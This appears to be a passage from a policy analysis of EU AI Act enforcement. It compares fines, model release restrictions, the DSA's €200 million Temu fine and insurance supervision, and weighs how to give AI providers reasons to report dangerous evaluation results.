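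If the frank provider reports before launch, it has no sales to lose from a market restriction, whereas the silent provider could lose €3 billion if it has to withdraw its model. But if both launch in good faith and discover the problem six months later, the provider that reports it gives the Commission the evidence for restricting its model, while the other keeps selling. The threat of withdrawal therefore encourages providers to report what they find before launch, but may discourage them from reporting what they find afterwards.

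A provider that reports a danger and fixes it should usually fare better when fines are set, because Article 55 of the AI Act requires both. The exception is a provider that reports its own past negligence, such as testing last year's model badly. Article 101, as the European Commission reproduces it, does not list self-reporting as a reason to reduce the fine. Reporting early still helps indirectly if the provider fixes the problem at once, because a shorter breach should mean a smaller fine.

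### Measures between talking and a recall

A governance add-on costs an insurer money every day until it repairs the defect. The AI Act has no equivalent, which leads to a second claim, that the Commission has few options between dialogue and measures too severe to be credible threats.

But the Commission could also use its power to restrict a model in ways much milder than a recall. For example, it could let a provider with a weak report keep its existing customers but accept no new ones until it supplies the missing analysis. The provider would lose some revenue each week until it repaired the report, so the restriction would work much like a governance add-on.

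The restriction would also help with the gap around Article 55, because the Commission could impose it without a prior evaluation. The Commission has apparently never tried this, and a provider would probably argue in court that a missing chapter is no reason to turn customers away. Unlike an add-on, the restriction would not be reviewed annually, so the Commission should state in its decision the condition for lifting it.

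Opening formal proceedings may also put pressure on a provider long before a fine. Christoph's example is the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Its risk-management duties took effect in August 2023. Within months the Commission opened proceedings against X, and it later did the same with TikTok, Meta and others. None of these early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that platforms began to take compliance more seriously. He gives no figures, so it is hard to know how much they changed.

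The Commission issued its first DSA fine in December 2025, charging X €120 million, according to Slaughter and May's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million under the DSA*. That was 28 months after the duties took effect. If the AI Office took equally long from August 2026, it would issue its first fine in December 2028. A provider that releases several models a year might not worry much about a penalty that far away.

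The claim is therefore right about money, because the Commission has no explicit power to impose daily charges on a model provider. It is too pessimistic about the alternatives, though nobody will know how credible the narrower ones are until the Commission uses them.

### The Temu fine and risks nobody investigated

The third claim is that fines for misleading answers do little about risks that nobody has investigated, because a provider that never ran a test has no result to hide.

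The case of Temu, an online marketplace, is the best reason to doubt that this is a general weakness of fines. On 28 May 2026, the European Commission (2026) fined Temu €200 million under the DSA for failing to properly assess the risk of illegal products on its platform. The Commission did not have to show that Temu had lied. *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the assessment underestimated concrete risks, lacked solid evidence and was neither specific nor comprehensive. An over-optimistic ORSA or model report could have the same faults.

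The AI Act allows a similar fine for a negligent risk assessment. Even a small chance of a fine that size could change a provider's decision. In the earlier example of a provider that thought its model was probably safe, skipping the test saved €3 million on average. A 1.5% chance of a €200 million fine for skipping the test would cancel that saving.

It would probably be harder to build such a case against an AI provider. The Paypers' *The European Commission fines Temu EUR 200 mln* says the evidence against Temu included its own risk assessments, answers to two formal requests, third-party submissions, and data from customs and market surveillance authorities. The authorities' data showed that many of the products tested broke the rules, so the Commission could compare those results with Temu's assessment without creating all the evidence itself.

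The Commission could get similar outside evidence for some AI risks. If hackers regularly used a model to break into companies, reports from the victims would show that the provider's low estimate of cyber risk was wrong. The Commission would not have such evidence on whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, so it would have to test the model or find a tester who had warned the provider that its evaluation was too weak.

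The Commission also took a long time to impose the fine, which came 19 months after it opened formal proceedings and 23 months after its first formal request for information. EUbusiness' *EU fines Temu EUR 200m for selling illegal products* reports that the proceedings began in October 2024 and that the preliminary findings followed in July 2025.

Politis' *EU Fines Temu €200 Million Over Dangerous Products and Failed Safety Checks* reports that Temu objected that the fine concerned its first assessment, from 2024, and did not reflect its current systems. Temu said it had since improved how it assesses risks. Unlike a governance add-on, a fine for the original failure still stands after the company fixes the problem. Otherwise, a company could submit a poor assessment and improve it only when questioned.

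The Commission also required Temu to submit an action plan by 28 August 2026. An advisory board then had a month to comment, and the Commission had another month to decide whether the plan was good enough. The DSA therefore allows the Commission to fine a company for a poor risk assessment and make it write a better one, whereas the AI Act may allow only the fine.

The claim is true of fines for misleading answers, but not of fines in general. The hardest cases for the Commission are new risks that no reasonable provider would have thought to test for, because it would struggle to prove negligence.

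### What would give firms a better reason to report?

The Commission probably doesn't need a new law to offer AI providers the kind of discount that Arlen and Kraakman propose. It could publish guidelines on how it will treat self-reporting when it sets a fine. Detailed proposals of this kind for the AI Act are hard to find.

The discount would have to be large. If a provider has a 20% chance of being caught, its fine must be cut by at least 80% before reporting costs it no more, on average, than staying silent. The drawbacks are that some negligent providers would be punished lightly, and that the Commission would have to argue with them about whether they reported before it started investigating them.

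It would be a mistake to reduce an insurer's add-on as a reward for honesty. Halving the €24 million add-on would leave the insurer €12 million short of the 99.5% standard, and its policyholders would bear the extra risk. It would be better to fine an insurer that stays silent for the capital costs it avoided. In the flood example, these would come to €7.2 million after five years, and the fine would have to be several times larger to make up for the chance that the insurer is never caught.

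Another option is to restrict a model's release when its report is weak. The Code of Practice already does something similar on a small scale by giving extra time for model reports only to providers acting in good faith. The EU could let a provider with a thorough report release its model to everyone, while one that skipped an important test could sell only to vetted customers until it had run the test. This limit would give providers a reason to look for problems before launch.

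No one seems to have worked out such a scheme for the AI Act. It would take the most work of the options here, because an already small staff would have to read and judge every report before release. Officials would sometimes hold back a safe model because its report was badly written, and providers might learn to write reports that only look thorough. A first step that takes less work would be to add the Article 55 duties to those the Commission can order a provider to comply with. The Commission could then at least demand the missing test.

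Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, describes a bill that US senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced on 24 September 2026. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At the maximum rate, one violation lasting a year would cost about $91 million. That would hurt a small developer, but a company that earns €3 billion a year from a model takes in more than €8 million a day and might simply pay.

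Protected incident reporting would help most with problems that a company discovers after launch. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a 2025 paper, notes that only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. Researchers have proposed many other systems, often with conflicting designs and goals. One reason for the conflict is that authorities that want to learn from incidents need companies to speak freely, while those that want to punish companies need evidence.

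The Commission offers limited protection to firms that report incidents. Under its template for serious incidents, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But the template does not include a promise to ignore the reported facts when the Commission considers a fine. American pilots get more protection because they report to NASA and a different agency decides on penalties, whereas the AI Office both receives the reports and supervises the companies.

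The EU could let a separate body receive voluntary reports of near misses and share them without company names. The scheme could exclude deliberate violations and serious harm, as the American aviation scheme excludes crimes and accidents. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that future incidents may fall outside the duty. The scheme could collect reports of such incidents without waiting for a court to decide what the Act covers. However, the AI Office would lose some evidence, and a company might report a problem mainly to keep the Office from using it as evidence.

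Authorities could also publish more of their findings. EIOPA expects that disclosing add-ons will improve insurers' risk management, and Christoph wants the Commission to use binding commitments transparently. Uuk reports that the groups behind the open letter to EU leaders want the EU to verify what providers declare about their models, including evaluation results and computing power use. Publishing the results of those checks would let customers see which reports they can trust.

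However, publicity can hurt the wrong company. If the Commission announces that the frank provider's model helped with a pathogen in 2% of attempts, customers may switch to the silent provider, whose model is just as dangerous. The Commission should therefore focus its publicity on how well each provider looked for risks. It could report that one provider made 200 attempts at each question and another made only one, without publishing the dangerous results. Virkkunen criticised Temu in this way. The Commission would have to leave out details that could help someone misuse a model, and check each finding carefully because a mistake could drive away a company's customers.

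The last proposal is to hold managers personally accountable. *Battle for our Souls*, the 2023 paper on corporate misconduct, argues for penalties on individuals and companies. Insurance supervisors can already take measures against board members. Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines only for providers, so fining AI executives personally would need a new law. Many of those executives live in the United States, where the EU would struggle to collect the fines.

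Personal penalties also have to be very large to deter managers from hiding bad results. In the earlier example, a manager who hides a test result gets a €2 million bonus for an on-time launch, with a 15% chance that the result comes out and the manager loses €1 million. Even if the company then takes back the bonus, the manager gains €1.55 million on average by hiding the result. The personal loss would have to exceed €11 million to make hiding it unprofitable. It would be much cheaper for the company to stop tying the bonus to the launch date. A regulator could support this by asking a named executive to certify that the model report lists every test the provider started, and by promising not to punish a tester who admits an honest mistake.
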